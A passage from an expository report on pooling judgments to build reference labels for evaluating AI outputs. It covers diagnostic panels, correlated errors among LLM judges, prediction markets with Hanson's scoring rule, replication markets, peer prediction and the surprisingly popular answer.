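The method's final estimates give B and C only a 40% chance of being right when they outvote A, so it sides with A on those 12 answers. If these estimates are correct, its labels are right 90% of the time, compared with 87.6% for a simple majority.

The method works here because A and B agree on 74 answers, while C agrees with A on 58 and with B on 56. If errors are independent, the best explanation is that C makes the most mistakes. This example assumes that safe and unsafe answers are equally common and that each judge is equally accurate on both. The full method instead estimates how common each label is and a separate error rate for each judge on each true label, so it can detect a judge who is reliable on safe answers but passes many unsafe ones.

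The method still needs judges who are mostly better than chance. Three judges with accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce exactly the same table, with every label reversed, and the votes can't rule this out. Independence matters even more. If B and C had both learned from the same outdated textbook, they would often agree on wrong answers, and the method would count their agreement as evidence of accuracy and lower its estimate for A. A few seed questions on the disputed items can reveal both problems.

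### Pooling physicians' diagnoses

Medicine is a good test of pooling because researchers can compare the combined answer with a known diagnosis. *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians* (Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues, 2019) used 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where physicians and medical students write cases and solve each other's. Of the 2,069 participants, about 60% were residents or fellows and 20% were students. Each person ranked possible diagnoses without seeing anyone else's list.

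To combine the lists, the researchers gave a person's top diagnosis one point, the next half a point, the one after that a third, and so on, then added up the points for each diagnosis. They counted any list as correct if its top three included a diagnosis the case's author had intended. Individuals were right 62.5% of the time. Groups of two were about 12.5 percentage points better, groups of five about 18 percentage points better, and groups of nine were right 85.6% of the time.

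That is higher than the 78% that the jury theorem would give nine independent judges on yes-or-no questions. Open-ended questions favour pooling because people who are wrong often name different diseases, which splits their votes, while people who know the right answer all vote for it. Allowing three diagnoses also gives the group more chances to include the right one. But groups of nine still beat individuals by 19.7 points when the researchers used only the top diagnosis from each person and each group.

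On the same platform, 54 specialists working alone were right 66.3% of the time on 166 cases in their own specialty, barely better than individual non-specialists, who got 63.9%. Groups of two people from other specialties reached 77.7% on such cases, and groups of nine reached 85.5%, though the estimate for nine is imprecise (95% confidence interval, 75% to 96%). The study shows that several non-specialists can replace one specialist on written cases. It did not test groups of specialists, so it does not show whether specialist knowledge would help a panel.

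One researcher decided by hand whether each diagnosis matched the author's. Laboratories that pool free-text answers must also first decide which answers mean the same thing. *Automating hybrid collective intelligence in open-ended medical diagnostics* describes software that does this by mapping each diagnosis to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary before adding up the points.

### When pooling helps

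Blanchard, Herzog and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Intelligence Increases Diagnostic Accuracy in a General Practice Setting*, compared several rules for combining doctors' diagnoses into one. They used data from two experiments with British family doctors. In one, 260 doctors diagnosed nine written cases, and in the other, 30 doctors examined actors playing 12 patients. They then simulated groups of three to nine doctors and used the different rules to choose each group's diagnosis.

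Choosing the most common diagnosis worked best throughout. Following the most confident doctor helped only a little, because confidence was weakly related to accuracy on the written cases and unrelated to it with the actors. Following the most experienced doctor made the groups less accurate than the average individual, which is consistent with the findings on years in practice.

As groups grew, their most common diagnosis was right more often on eight of the nine written cases but less often on five of the twelve acted ones. Pooling worked when more doctors chose the right diagnosis than any single wrong one, and worked better still when the doctors who were wrong made different mistakes. Individuals were right only 48% of the time on the acted cases, so a wrong diagnosis was more often the most common one. Some doctors had seen a computer-generated list of possible diagnoses early in the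 consultation. This made them more accurate individually, and pooling their answers gave the best results. A laboratory might likewise get more from its panel by giving every judge the relevant guidelines first.

A related study, *Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs*, compared groups of clinicians reading images of the lower spine with their best member instead of their average one. Groups beat their best reader if the members were about equally accurate, but the best reader won if their accuracy differed too much. So a laboratory that doesn't know how accurate its judges are should pool their judgments, and one with good records of their accuracy should consider relying on the best judge.

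Few laboratories have enough seed questions to rank judges of similar accuracy, but combining their judgments is better than choosing among them. A much shorter test can distinguish a judge with 70% accuracy from one with 90%, and a gap that large justifies dropping the weaker judge.

### What discussion adds

Voting treats each judgment as final, but a judge who has overlooked something may change their mind once a colleague points it out. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much this matters for diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina. Three retina specialists separately graded 1,813 images on a five-level scale, then discussed every image they disagreed on until they agreed.

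After discussion, the specialists classed 210 images as moderate or worse. The majority vote of their original grades had missed 25 of these, or 11.9%, and had rated 22 of the 25 as completely healthy. Individually, the specialists had missed between 18% and 26%. They also downgraded ten images that the majority vote had classed as moderate or worse. Many disputes concerned tiny bulges in blood vessels that graders had overlooked, or specks of dust on the lens that looked like these bulges. The specialists also found that they had been drawing the boundaries between grades differently, and agreed on more exact definitions.

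The same three people produced both references, and no later outcome or better scan confirmed the final grades, so the 11.9% is not a measured error rate in the usual sense. It is reasonable to trust the second look when it finds an overlooked bulge, since anyone can check whether the bulge is there, but when a grade is borderline, the three may have agreed on a convention rather than reached a more accurate answer.

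The choice of reference changed how good an AI model appeared to be. Krause and colleagues measured three versions of their model by the probability that it would score a randomly chosen image with moderate or worse disease above one without:

| Reference | Original model | With sharper images | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 0.952 | 0.978 | 0.986 |
| Grades after discussion | 0.942 | 0.960 | 0.986 |

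A developer who used the majority vote would have concluded that the last round of changes cut the model's ranking errors from 2.2% to 1.4%. Measured against the discussed grades, the same changes cut errors from 4.0% to 1.4%, so the majority vote hid most of the improvement.

Discussing every image in a training set would take too long, so the team trained the model on about 1.7 million images with ordinary grades. Graders discussed only the test images and the 3,737 development images (0.22% of the development set) that the team used to choose the model's settings.

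### Matching the rule to the type of mistake

Krause's study had only one panel, so it could not show whether another would have reached the same conclusions. Duggan, Reicher and colleagues (2021), in *Improving reference standards for validation of AI-based radiography*, used two panels. Three radiologists from each panel read each of 1,100 chest X-rays, looking for six kinds of abnormality. Each panel then separately discussed its own disagreements. The table shows how well the two panels agreed under different rules, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does.

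| Finding | Single readers | Majority vote | Any one reader | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy areas in the lung | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Fluid in the lung | 0.23 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Fracture | 0.51 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| Nodule | 0.18 | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.51 |

Under the "any one reader" rule, a panel reports an abnormality if even one member saw it. The rule worked best for fractures because radiologists disagree about them mainly when someone has missed one. Once a reader pointed out a fracture, the others nearly always accepted it. Readers disagreed about fluid in the lung because they set different thresholds for calling it abnormal, and discussion helped most there. For cloudy areas, they disagreed about what the cloudiness meant, and a majority vote did as well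 as discussion.

A panel that accepts any single member's report finds more problems but also raises more false alarms. If three independent readers each spot 75% of fractures and wrongly report one in 5% of healthy patients, the panel will catch 98% of fractures and raise a false alarm for 14% of healthy patients. A laboratory could use the same rule when reviewers look for hidden flaws in a model's code. A reviewer who finds a real flaw is right however many colleagues missed it, and the others can check the flagged line to weed out false alarms. The rule would work poorly for deciding whether an answer is too blunt, since almost any answer will seem too blunt to someone.

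Duggan and colleagues measured agreement, so the table cannot show which rule was most accurate. Discussion of one X-ray led the two panels to opposite conclusions about a collapsed lung. A laboratory with only one panel would have had a consensus and no sign that anything was wrong.

### Dominant voices and senior arbiters

A discussion can also spread a mistake. If a confident or senior member persuades the others, a panel that was split two to one in favour of the right answer may end up unanimously wrong. Their agreement is then no stronger evidence than one person's opinion.

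Duggan and colleagues tried to limit this by holding the discussion in writing. The radiologists read each other's labels and comments on a website, in a random order and without names, so they could not defer to a colleague's rank. The panels settled 88% of their disagreements within two rounds, without having to find a time when all three members were free. The study had no comparison group whose members knew each other's names, so it did not measure how much anonymity helped. Laboratories can also have judges answer again in private after a discussion, as Burgman's participants did. It is also useful to keep the original answers, because only those can show how independent the judges were.

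Many medical studies use a cheaper arrangement, in which two people grade each item and a third, usually more senior, decides when they differ. If all three are right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the result is right 90% of the time, the same as a majority of three, but the third person grades only the 32% of items on which the first two disagree. If the third person is right 90% of the time on those items, overall accuracy rises to 93%.

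That advantage depends on the arbiter being more accurate, and the evidence on seniority gives little reason to assume this. The disputed items are also likely to be harder than average, so the arbiter may do worse on them than usual. And the arbiter never sees the items on which both graders made the same mistake, which make up 4% of all items if errors are independent and 8.8% if they are correlated at ρ = 0.3.

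Abramowitz and colleagues studied a related arrangement used by academic conferences, where senior chairs decide how much weight to give each reviewer. In their simulations, appointing more than one chair rarely helped, and people were often more useful as additional reviewers than as chairs.

### Panels of model judges

AI grading is cheap enough for a laboratory to have ten models judge every item. Developers often choose models from different companies, hoping their errors will be independent, but the evidence suggests they are not.

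*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference label for each of 1,000 items was the majority view of 100 human annotators. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but the expected number would have been less than one if their errors had been independent.

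The panel was right on 72.0% of items, which was better than its average member (67.5%) but about the same as its best (71.8%). Independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best single model beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. Kohli also tried weighting the models by accuracy and applying the Dawid–Skene method. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges, even with access to the correct labels.

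Other studies have found the same pattern in different tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3% on multiple-choice questions, below the best model's 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model chose the right answer, but models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *RoPoLL* (2026) reports that correlations between model judges typically range from 0.3 to 0.7.

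More capable models still make correlated errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to share more of their errors. It also found that a Google model and a Writer model gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between them. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of responses where the better one was known. Each model was right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. On a second dataset, about the safety of responses, the majority vote was right 68% of the time, while the individual models averaged 71%.

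Wrong reference labels could account for part of this correlation. If several judges with independent errors are each right 95% of the time and 4% of a test's labels are wrong, the mislabeled items alone would produce a measured correlation of about 0.40, because most of the judges answer those items correctly and are marked wrong together. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of the labels hardly changed the correlation among ten weaker models. But weaker models make many errors of their own, so bad labels affect their results much less than those of very accurate models.

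Errors that judges share can make a comparison between two AI systems look more certain than it is. If ten model judges each grade the same 100 items, a researcher has 1,000 votes but only 100 items. In up to 28% of Hossain and colleagues' comparisons, counting every vote as independent evidence produced a statistically significant difference that disappeared when they treated each item as one observation.

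### Whether to keep weak model judges

Since weaker models make different mistakes from strong ones, adding them should make a panel more diverse. Hossain and colleagues added five small models to a panel of six leading ones. On the first dataset, the effective number of judges doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the accuracy of the majority vote rose only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The three models from different companies did better without the others, at 93.3%. On the safety dataset, where the leading models were much less accurate, the mixed panel did best, at 71.3%. Weak judges may therefore be worth including where strong ones are less accurate, but these differences are small for tests of 300 to 400 items.

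In Li's results before any recalibration, small panels of the best judges were more accurate than full panels. On JudgeBench, a test with objectively correct answers, a simple majority vote of 38 judges was right 70.4% of the time. Weighting all 38 by log-odds raised accuracy to 73.9%, while using only the three best judges raised it to 80.3%. On another test, with 104 judges, the five best scored 95.9% and the full weighted panel scored 93.6%.

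Li nevertheless recommends keeping every judge if the goal is a well-calibrated probability. In theory, an extra judge can't make the best possible forecast worse, because an ideal rule would ignore a useless vote. Li reports that the full panel produced better probabilities than a selection of judges once the probabilities had been rescaled to match known answers. But those results look too good, which suggests a fault in the test. After the rescaling, the plain majority vote on JudgeBench typically gave the right answer a probability of about 98%, although the same vote had been wrong on almost 30% of items. Adjusting a panel's confidence should not correct so many wrong answers.

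In practice, a laboratory has a limited number of human labels from which to learn how far to trust each judge. Zhu and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, tested two ways of combining the votes of seven model judges. One used simple averages or weights, and the other used a table that learned the correct answer for every combination of votes. The table can capture more complex patterns, such as a judge that is reliable only when another disagrees, but seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations, each of which needs its own labelled examples. The simpler methods won in 16 of 20 tests. Zhu and Rao conclude that another judge is worth adding only if there are enough human labels to learn how to use its votes. *Who can we trust?* (2026) instead estimates each model's reliability from the votes themselves while ranking the responses. This needs fewer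 human labels, but it leaves the laboratory without an outside check for errors that the models share.

A small set of human-checked items is therefore more useful than a tenth model. It can show which judges are accurate, which fail together, and whether the panel beats its best member. The set should include items on which the models agree, because they can all be wrong. In Kohli's study, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and wrong on about one in eleven of them.

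## Can prediction markets decide whose judgment counts?

A laboratory that pools its judges' votes has to decide how much weight each judge gets, but nobody has to make that decision in a prediction market. The market price is the forecast, and traders who feel sure can move it further by staking more. Past winners also have more money to stake.

### How money becomes weight

Suppose Maya and Tom each have $100 to bet on an event. Maya thinks it has an 80% chance of happening, and Tom thinks 40%. Both size their bets by the Kelly rule, which is designed to make a bettor's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. Their bets balance at a price equal to the average of their beliefs, weighted by their money, which is 60%. If the event happens, each ends up with $100 times their own probability divided by the price, so Maya has $133 and Tom has $67. If Maya again thinks 80% and Tom 40%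 for the next event, the price will be 67%, because Maya's opinion now counts twice as much as Tom's.

If all traders start with the same amount and bet in this way, the trader with the best logarithmic score will be the richest after many events. The market thus gives more influence to traders who have forecast well, much as Cooke's performance weights do for experts, but without an analyst to calculate the weights.

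Real traders are less disciplined, and one large, lucky bet can put someone at the top. That may be why traders' rankings in the Good Judgment Project changed so much from season to season. Even so, the very top earners were good judges. *Crowd Prediction Systems* followed 21 people who became superforecasters through their market earnings. After they joined teams whose probability estimates were scored directly, they were about as accurate as the 51 who had qualified through their Brier scores.

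### Hanson's market scoring rule

In an ordinary market, a trader needs someone to take the other side of the bet. On an obscure question there may be nobody. The economist Robin Hanson designed a market in which a computer program always takes the other side, paid for by a sponsor. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes it as a scoring rule that people share. Anyone can replace the current probability with a new one. They receive the score that the new probability earns and pay the score that the old one earns. With the logarithmic rule, a trader who moves the price from p to q receives

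b·ln(q / p) if the event happens, and

b·ln((1 − q) / (1 − p)) if it doesn't.

A negative amount is a loss. The sponsor chooses b, which sets the size of the stakes. With b = 100 and a starting price of 0.5, two trades might go like this:

| | Event happens | Event doesn't happen |
|---|---|---|
| First trader moves the price from 0.5 to 0.8 | +47.0 | −91.6 |
| Second trader moves it from 0.8 to 0.6 | −28.8 | +69.3 |
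| Sponsor | −18.2 | +22.3 |

If the first trader believes the chance is 80%, she expects to gain 0.8 × 47.0 − 0.2 × 91.6, or about 19 points. Because the logarithmic score is proper, no other price would give her a higher expected gain.

Each trader pays off the one before, so the sponsor pays only for the difference between the first price and the last, however many people trade. If the price starts at 0.5, the most the sponsor can lose is b·ln 2, or 69 points, which happens when traders push the price all the way to the correct answer. A larger b gives people more reason to research the question but costs the sponsor more. *LMSR subsidy parameter is the price of information* recommends choosing b according to how important the question is.

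### Markets against polls

The main alternative is a prediction poll, in which people state their probabilities and a formula combines them. *Distilling the Wisdom of Crowds* (2017) reports a randomised comparison of the two methods from the Good Judgment Project, with more than 2,400 participants and 261 events. Market prices were more accurate than the simple average of the polls. But according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, the best results came from teams of up to 15 people when a formula combined their forecasts using past accuracy.

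That experiment used ordinary markets, where traders bet against one another. *Crowd Prediction Systems* repeated the comparison with Hanson's type of market and added separate groups of superforecasters. All four groups answered the same 136 questions. The scores below are Brier scores on the 0-to-2 scale, where lower is better.

| | Forecasters | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forecasters, market | 404 | 0.215 |
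| Ordinary forecasters, team poll | 430 | 0.203 |
| Superforecasters, market | 122 | 0.173 |
| Superforecasters, team poll | 139 | 0.156 |

Using superforecasters cut the error by about 21%. Using polls instead of markets made a much smaller difference, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.13). Even two superforecaster teams, totaling 24 to 28 people, beat the plain average of the ordinary teams.

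The superforecasters were not assigned at random, and many chose their own format. Team members could also share information, while traders worked alone. The market for ordinary forecasters contained no superforecasters, so the study does not show whether an open market would have found the best forecasters and given them enough weight.

In *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019) tested the weighting more directly by also asking traders to state their beliefs. Combining these stated beliefs with the market prices gave significantly better forecasts than the prices alone, so the traders knew things that the prices did not fully reflect.

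### Betting on whether studies replicate

Most of these questions concerned world events. An AI laboratory more often needs to judge the quality of existing work that is expensive to check properly. Social scientists face a similar problem with published studies. They can test whether a result holds up by repeating the study with new participants, but they can't afford to repeat every study.

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four projects in which researchers answered a survey about such replications and then bet on them. Market prices fell on the right side of 50% for 73% of the 103 findings, and the same people's average survey answers did so for 66%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.29). Market prices also had a smaller average error than the survey answers (0.384 against 0.423), and that difference was statistically significant.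 Traders were too optimistic, since the average price was 63% and only 49% of the findings replicated. Their predictions of failure were more reliable than their predictions of success. Of the 31 findings priced below 50%, 28 failed to replicate, but so did 25 of the other 72.

In a newer project, reported in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026), markets and surveys were each right on 18 of 28 studies (64%). Predicting that every study would replicate would have been right on 16. Market prices correlated more strongly with the outcomes than survey answers did (0.43 against 0.26), but both estimates are imprecise. Chandrashekar and colleagues doubt that the small gain justifies the extra cost of a market. They also point out that people always answered the survey before trading, which may have made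 their answers more careful than those in a survey with no market to follow.

A simple rule based on p-values does about as well as either. The p-value of a study is the probability of getting a result at least as strong if there were no real effect. In Gordon and colleagues' data, 74% of findings with a p-value of at most 0.005 replicated, compared with 28% of the rest. Someone who predicted that only the first group would replicate would have been right about 73% of the time, the same as the market. In a project on COVID-19 research, trading may even have made the forecasts worse. *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints* reports that starting prices based only on p-values were right 76% of the time, final prices 69% and average survey answers 72%, though these figures differ by only a few claims.

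Group discussion is another alternative to prediction markets. *Predicting and reasoning about replicability using structured groups* reports that small groups who discussed 25 claims were right on 84% of them. Markets on the projects that supplied those claims were right 71% to 86% of the time. A market also can't produce knowledge that none of its traders have. In *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, 39 researchers bet on 22 hypotheses in new kinds of experiment, and neither their prices nor their survey answers predicted the results well.

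These projects tested only one of the two ways a market weights people. Traders' confidence affected the prices, but their past success in the same market could not, because the outcomes came after trading had closed and nobody could use winnings from one study to bet more on the next.

### Thin trading, manipulation and long waits

Markets need enough traders. In the third season of the Good Judgment Project, researchers randomly assigned people to an ordinary market or one of Hanson's type. Over 147 questions, Hanson's market had a 14% lower Brier score (0.211 against 0.245), and its advantage tended to be larger on questions with few traders. The automatic partner therefore helps, but it can't supply information, so if nobody trades, the price stays at the sponsor's first guess.

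People may also trade to move the price rather than to profit. Suppose an event has a 50% chance and someone pushes its price from 0.5 to 0.8. With b = 100, they lose 22 points on average, and whoever pushes the price back gains the same amount on average. Other traders therefore have a reason to correct the manipulation, provided that somebody notices it and has enough points left. Manipulation can still be worthwhile for someone who cares about more than the bet, as a company would if the price decided whether it could release a product. If every account starts with free points, one person with ten accounts also has ten times the influence.

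Prices are less reliable for rare events. Suppose the market puts the chance of a disaster at 1% and a trader is sure the real chance is 0.1%. With b = 100, the trader must risk 230 points to correct the price and can win less than one. Few people will bother, so the price is likely to stay too high. Correcting the opposite mistake is more attractive, because a trader who moves the price from 0.1% to 1% risks less than one point to win 230. A laboratory can partly avoid the problem by asking about groups, for instance how many of 1,000 answers are dangerous. This gives a useful rate but does not identify the dangerous answers.

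Traders also have less reason to correct a price when the outcome is far off. A contract that costs $0.90 and is certain to pay $1 in three years earns 3.6% a year, so a trader who can get 4% from a bank should not buy it. To offset this, a sponsor can pay interest on the money traders have tied up. In the Good Judgment Project, ordinary markets did worse than team polls when the outcome was months away and about as well in the last few weeks.

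A US defence research programme called SCORE ran into this problem on a large scale. One of its teams, Replication Markets, began trading on 3,000 social science claims in 2019, knowing that the first outcomes were at least a year away. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Markets*, worried that the delay would drive people away, so they also gave monthly prizes for survey answers, using a method that doesn't require outcomes. The pandemic then delayed the replications. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) announced the main results that April.

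### Someone has to declare the outcome

Every bet needs a person or a rule to settle it. For an election this is usually easy, but a replication can be ambiguous. *You are invited to join Replication Markets* (2019), a blog post about the project, objects to declaring replications a "success" or a "failure", because a study can provide poor evidence for a true claim. Three of the four projects that Gordon and colleagues pooled counted a replication as successful if its p-value was below 0.05, while the fourth required one below 0.0001. In Chandrashekar and colleagues' project, the result of the test that traders had bet on sometimes differed, in either direction, from the conclusion of the full replication report.

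For most AI outputs, the only outcome available to settle a bet is another judgment. If traders bet on whether a medical answer is safe, someone has to decide whether it is, so the laboratory still has to choose a reference judge.

That judge's mistakes then count as right answers. If the panel that settles the bets has missed the trial on the dangerous dose, a trader who has read the trial and knows the panel well makes money by betting that the panel will call the dose safe. The laboratory can use the market to find the traders who best predict the panel, but those traders are also the most accurate judges only if the panel is usually right.

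### Betting on what an expert panel would decide

A market can still save money if the laboratory trusts a panel but can't afford to have it grade every answer. Traders bet on how the panel would grade each answer, and the panel grades only a random sample. The prices serve as provisional labels for the rest.

Because the panel grades only a random sample of items, most bets never settle. Traders might therefore concentrate on items they expect the panel to grade. If prices affect which items go to the panel, traders might also push prices to get their favourite bets settled. Liu and colleagues describe a solution in which the laboratory gives each item a known, nonzero chance of selection and divides the payments by that chance. If an item has a 5% chance, its bets pay 20 times the normal amount when the panel grades it and nothing otherwise. The average payment is then the same as if the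 panel graded everything, so traders have no reason to favour one item over another.

Here is what this might cost for 1,000 medical answers, with invented prices. Five specialists each spend 15 minutes on an answer at $200 an hour, so the panel costs $250 per answer. The laboratory sends it 50 answers, chosen at random after trading closes, and sets b at $50. If trading moves prices from 50% to either 95% or 5%, and those prices are calibrated, the average payment to traders for each answer is

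50 × (0.95 × ln(0.95 / 0.5) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 / 0.5)) = $24.73

That would pay for about five people to read the answer for five minutes each at $60 an hour. The laboratory could also hire five readers per answer directly and average their probabilities, weighting each reader by their accuracy against the 50 panel verdicts.

| | Panel grades all 1,000 | Market, panel grades 50 | Paid readers, panel grades 50 |
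|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | $250,000 | $12,500 | $12,500 |
| Traders or readers | – | $24,700 | $25,000 |
| Total | $250,000 | $37,200 | $37,500 |

Both alternatives save about 85%, mostly from the sampling. Traders could win at most about $34,700 from the laboratory, which would bring the market's total to $47,200.

The market's advantage is that traders can skip answers whose price already looks right and spend their time on the others. But a trader who moves one price from 0.5 to 0.8 wins $470 or loses $916 if the panel grades that answer, and gets nothing if it doesn't, which is most of the time. Many physicians would refuse such risky bets. Paid readers don't face this risk, and because they don't see a price, their judgments stay independent enough for the laboratory to study their mistakes. Since surveys have come close to markets in accuracy, paid readers look like the better first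 choice.

The laboratory would also have to keep the model's developers out of the market, because inflating the prices would cost them little compared with the value of a model release. If each answer really had a 50% chance of passing and nobody traded against them, raising all 1,000 prices to 80% would cost them about $11,000 on average.

Fifty verdicts are enough to show that a market has failed, but too few to measure a good market's accuracy precisely. If prices correctly predict the panel's verdict on 45 of the 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 78% to 97%. A flat 5% sample also often misses rare failures. If ten of the 1,000 answers are dangerous, the panel has a 60% chance of seeing none of them.

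The laboratory can do better by using the prices to choose which answers the panel checks. Suppose traders mark 40 answers as suspicious, including eight of the ten dangerous ones. If the panel grades a random 20 of those 40 and a random 30 of the other 960, it will find about four dangerous answers on average instead of 0.5, for the same money. Bets on the suspicious answers then pay twice the normal amount, and bets on the others pay 32 times the normal amount.

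Social scientists have tried both kinds of sampling on published studies. In one project, 162 of them traded on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, and researchers then repeated the 12 with the highest prices, the 12 with the lowest, and two chosen at random. Center for Open Science's *Decision markets predict replicability of online experiments* reports that 83% of the top group replicated, compared with 33% of the bottom group. But according to *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, the prices correlated at 0.90 with the average survey answers, so a survey would have picked many of the same studies.

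Replication Markets is the larger test. *Estimating credibility of science claims* (Gordon, 2021) describes its rules. Researchers planned to replicate about 3.3% of the 3,000 claims, and bets on the rest paid nothing. Starting prices were 80%, 40% or 30%, depending on the claim's p-value. Each trader got 300 points for a round of about 300 claims. Moving a single price from 50% to 80% put 132 points at risk, so traders had to save their points for the prices they disagreed with most. The market prizes came to about $9,000 a round, or $30 per claim.

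In the first round, 218 active traders made 1,729 trades, fewer than six per claim, compared with an average of 76 per finding in the earlier projects. The organisers had hoped for an accuracy above 80%, according to their invitation, *Help forecast study replication in this social science*. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* compares the forecasts with 37 large replications and reports a typical accuracy of 73%. A separate team, whose members discussed claims in groups, reached 68%, and the team and the traders ranked the claims equally well. Because there were so few trades per claim, much of the traders' accuracy may have come from the p-values behind the starting prices.

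An AI laboratory could likewise use a model judge's estimates as the starting prices and pay people to correct them. It should then check whether the final prices match the panel's verdicts better than the starting prices did.

AI models could also do some of the trading. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that in SCORE, neither markets made up entirely of software traders nor other automated systems could tell which claims would replicate. Mixed markets look more promising. *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* reports that in most cases, a market of software traders forecast as well or better when people were added. Automated forecasts are also getting better. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* (Center for Open Science) describes a public contest in which no team beat a constant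 forecast of 50% in the first round, but every team's best model did in the second.

Markets handle duplicate judges better than votes do. Ten copies of one model cast ten identical votes, but in a market, once the first copy has moved the price to its own estimate, the other nine have no reason to trade. This protection disappears if someone else then corrects the price, because each copy can spend its own money moving it back.

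## How can judges be scored when no answer is available?

Prediction markets and track records work only when someone can determine the answer. For some questions nobody can, such as whether a patient who waited at home would have done better in an emergency department. A laboratory can still compare its judges with one another. If one physician finds a dangerous error in an answer, a second physician who reads the answer separately is more likely to find the error too, so each report is evidence about the other.

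### Peer prediction

The simplest way to use this evidence is to pay two judges whenever they agree. Suppose two physicians, Ruth and Omar, separately read a model's medical answers. Both know that 90% of the answers are safe and that each of them forms the right impression 80% of the time. Ruth reads an answer that looks unsafe to her. Because unsafe answers are rare, this one has only a 31% chance of being unsafe and a 38% chance of looking unsafe to Omar. Ruth is therefore more likely to get paid if she hides her impression and says "safe".

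Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed a better payment in 2005, called peer prediction. It treats Ruth's report as a forecast of Omar's. Omar calls 26% of all answers unsafe. The figure rises to 38% for answers that Ruth calls unsafe and falls to 22% for those she calls safe. The laboratory pays Ruth according to how much her report raised the probability of what Omar then said:

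100 × ln( P(Omar's report | Ruth's report) / P(Omar's report) )

| | Omar says "unsafe" | Omar says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth says "unsafe" | +39.2 | −18.4 |
| Ruth says "safe" | −18.4 | +5.7 |

When an answer looks unsafe to Ruth, she gains 3.7 points on average by saying so and loses 3.6 by saying "safe". Honesty also scores higher when the answer looks safe. If either Ruth or Omar is honest, the other does best by being honest too. Game theorists call this an equilibrium, because neither can gain by changing their behaviour alone.

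Unfortunately, honest work isn't the only equilibrium. If Omar says "safe" every time without reading anything, Ruth gets 5.7 points per answer by doing the same and loses 18.4 whenever she reports a problem. They would each get only about 1.3 points per answer by working honestly.

Later versions remove this temptation by comparing reports across many answers. The laboratory could pay the judges based on how often their reports on the same answer match, minus how often Ruth's report on one answer matches Omar's on another. Always saying "safe" then earns 100% − 100%, or nothing. Honest reports earn 68.0% − 61.5%, or 6.5 percentage points. But two lazy judges could both approve every answer longer than 200 words and reject the rest. If half of the answers are that long, the judges earn 100% − 50%, or 50 percentage points. The payment rewards any pattern that the judges share, even one unrelated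 to medicine. *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) describes the experiments on peer prediction as limited, with mixed results.

### The surprisingly popular answer

A laboratory can learn more by also asking each judge to predict how the other judges will answer. In *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017) asked people whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most said yes, because Philadelphia is a large, historic city, but the capital is Harrisburg. Giving more weight to confident people didn't help, because both sides were about equally sure. So the researchers also asked everyone to predict the vote, and picked the answer that got more votes than people had predicted.

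They use a simple model to explain why this "surprisingly popular" answer should be right. Suppose everyone knows that about 95% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital, and about 67% if it weren't, since some people would then have heard that Harrisburg is. Before considering their own memory, everyone gives Philadelphia a 58% chance. A person who leans towards yes is then 67% sure, and predicts that 0.67 × 95% + 0.33 × 67%, or 86%, will say yes. A person who has heard that Harrisburg is the capital is 83% sure of no, but predicts that 71% will say yes. The average prediction is 81%, but only 67% say yes, because Philadelphia isn't the capital. "No" gets 33% of the votes instead of the predicted 19%, so the rule picks "no".

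Prelec and his co-authors compare this with a model of a second question, whether Columbia is the capital of South Carolina, to which the right answer is yes:

| | Philadelphia | Columbia |
|---|---|---|
| People who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say yes | 67% | 67% |
| Confidence of those who say no | 83% | 83% |
| Average prediction of the yes vote | 81% | 42% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

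Both questions have the same votes and confidence levels, so no formula that uses only those could get both right. A formula needs the predictions to tell the questions apart.

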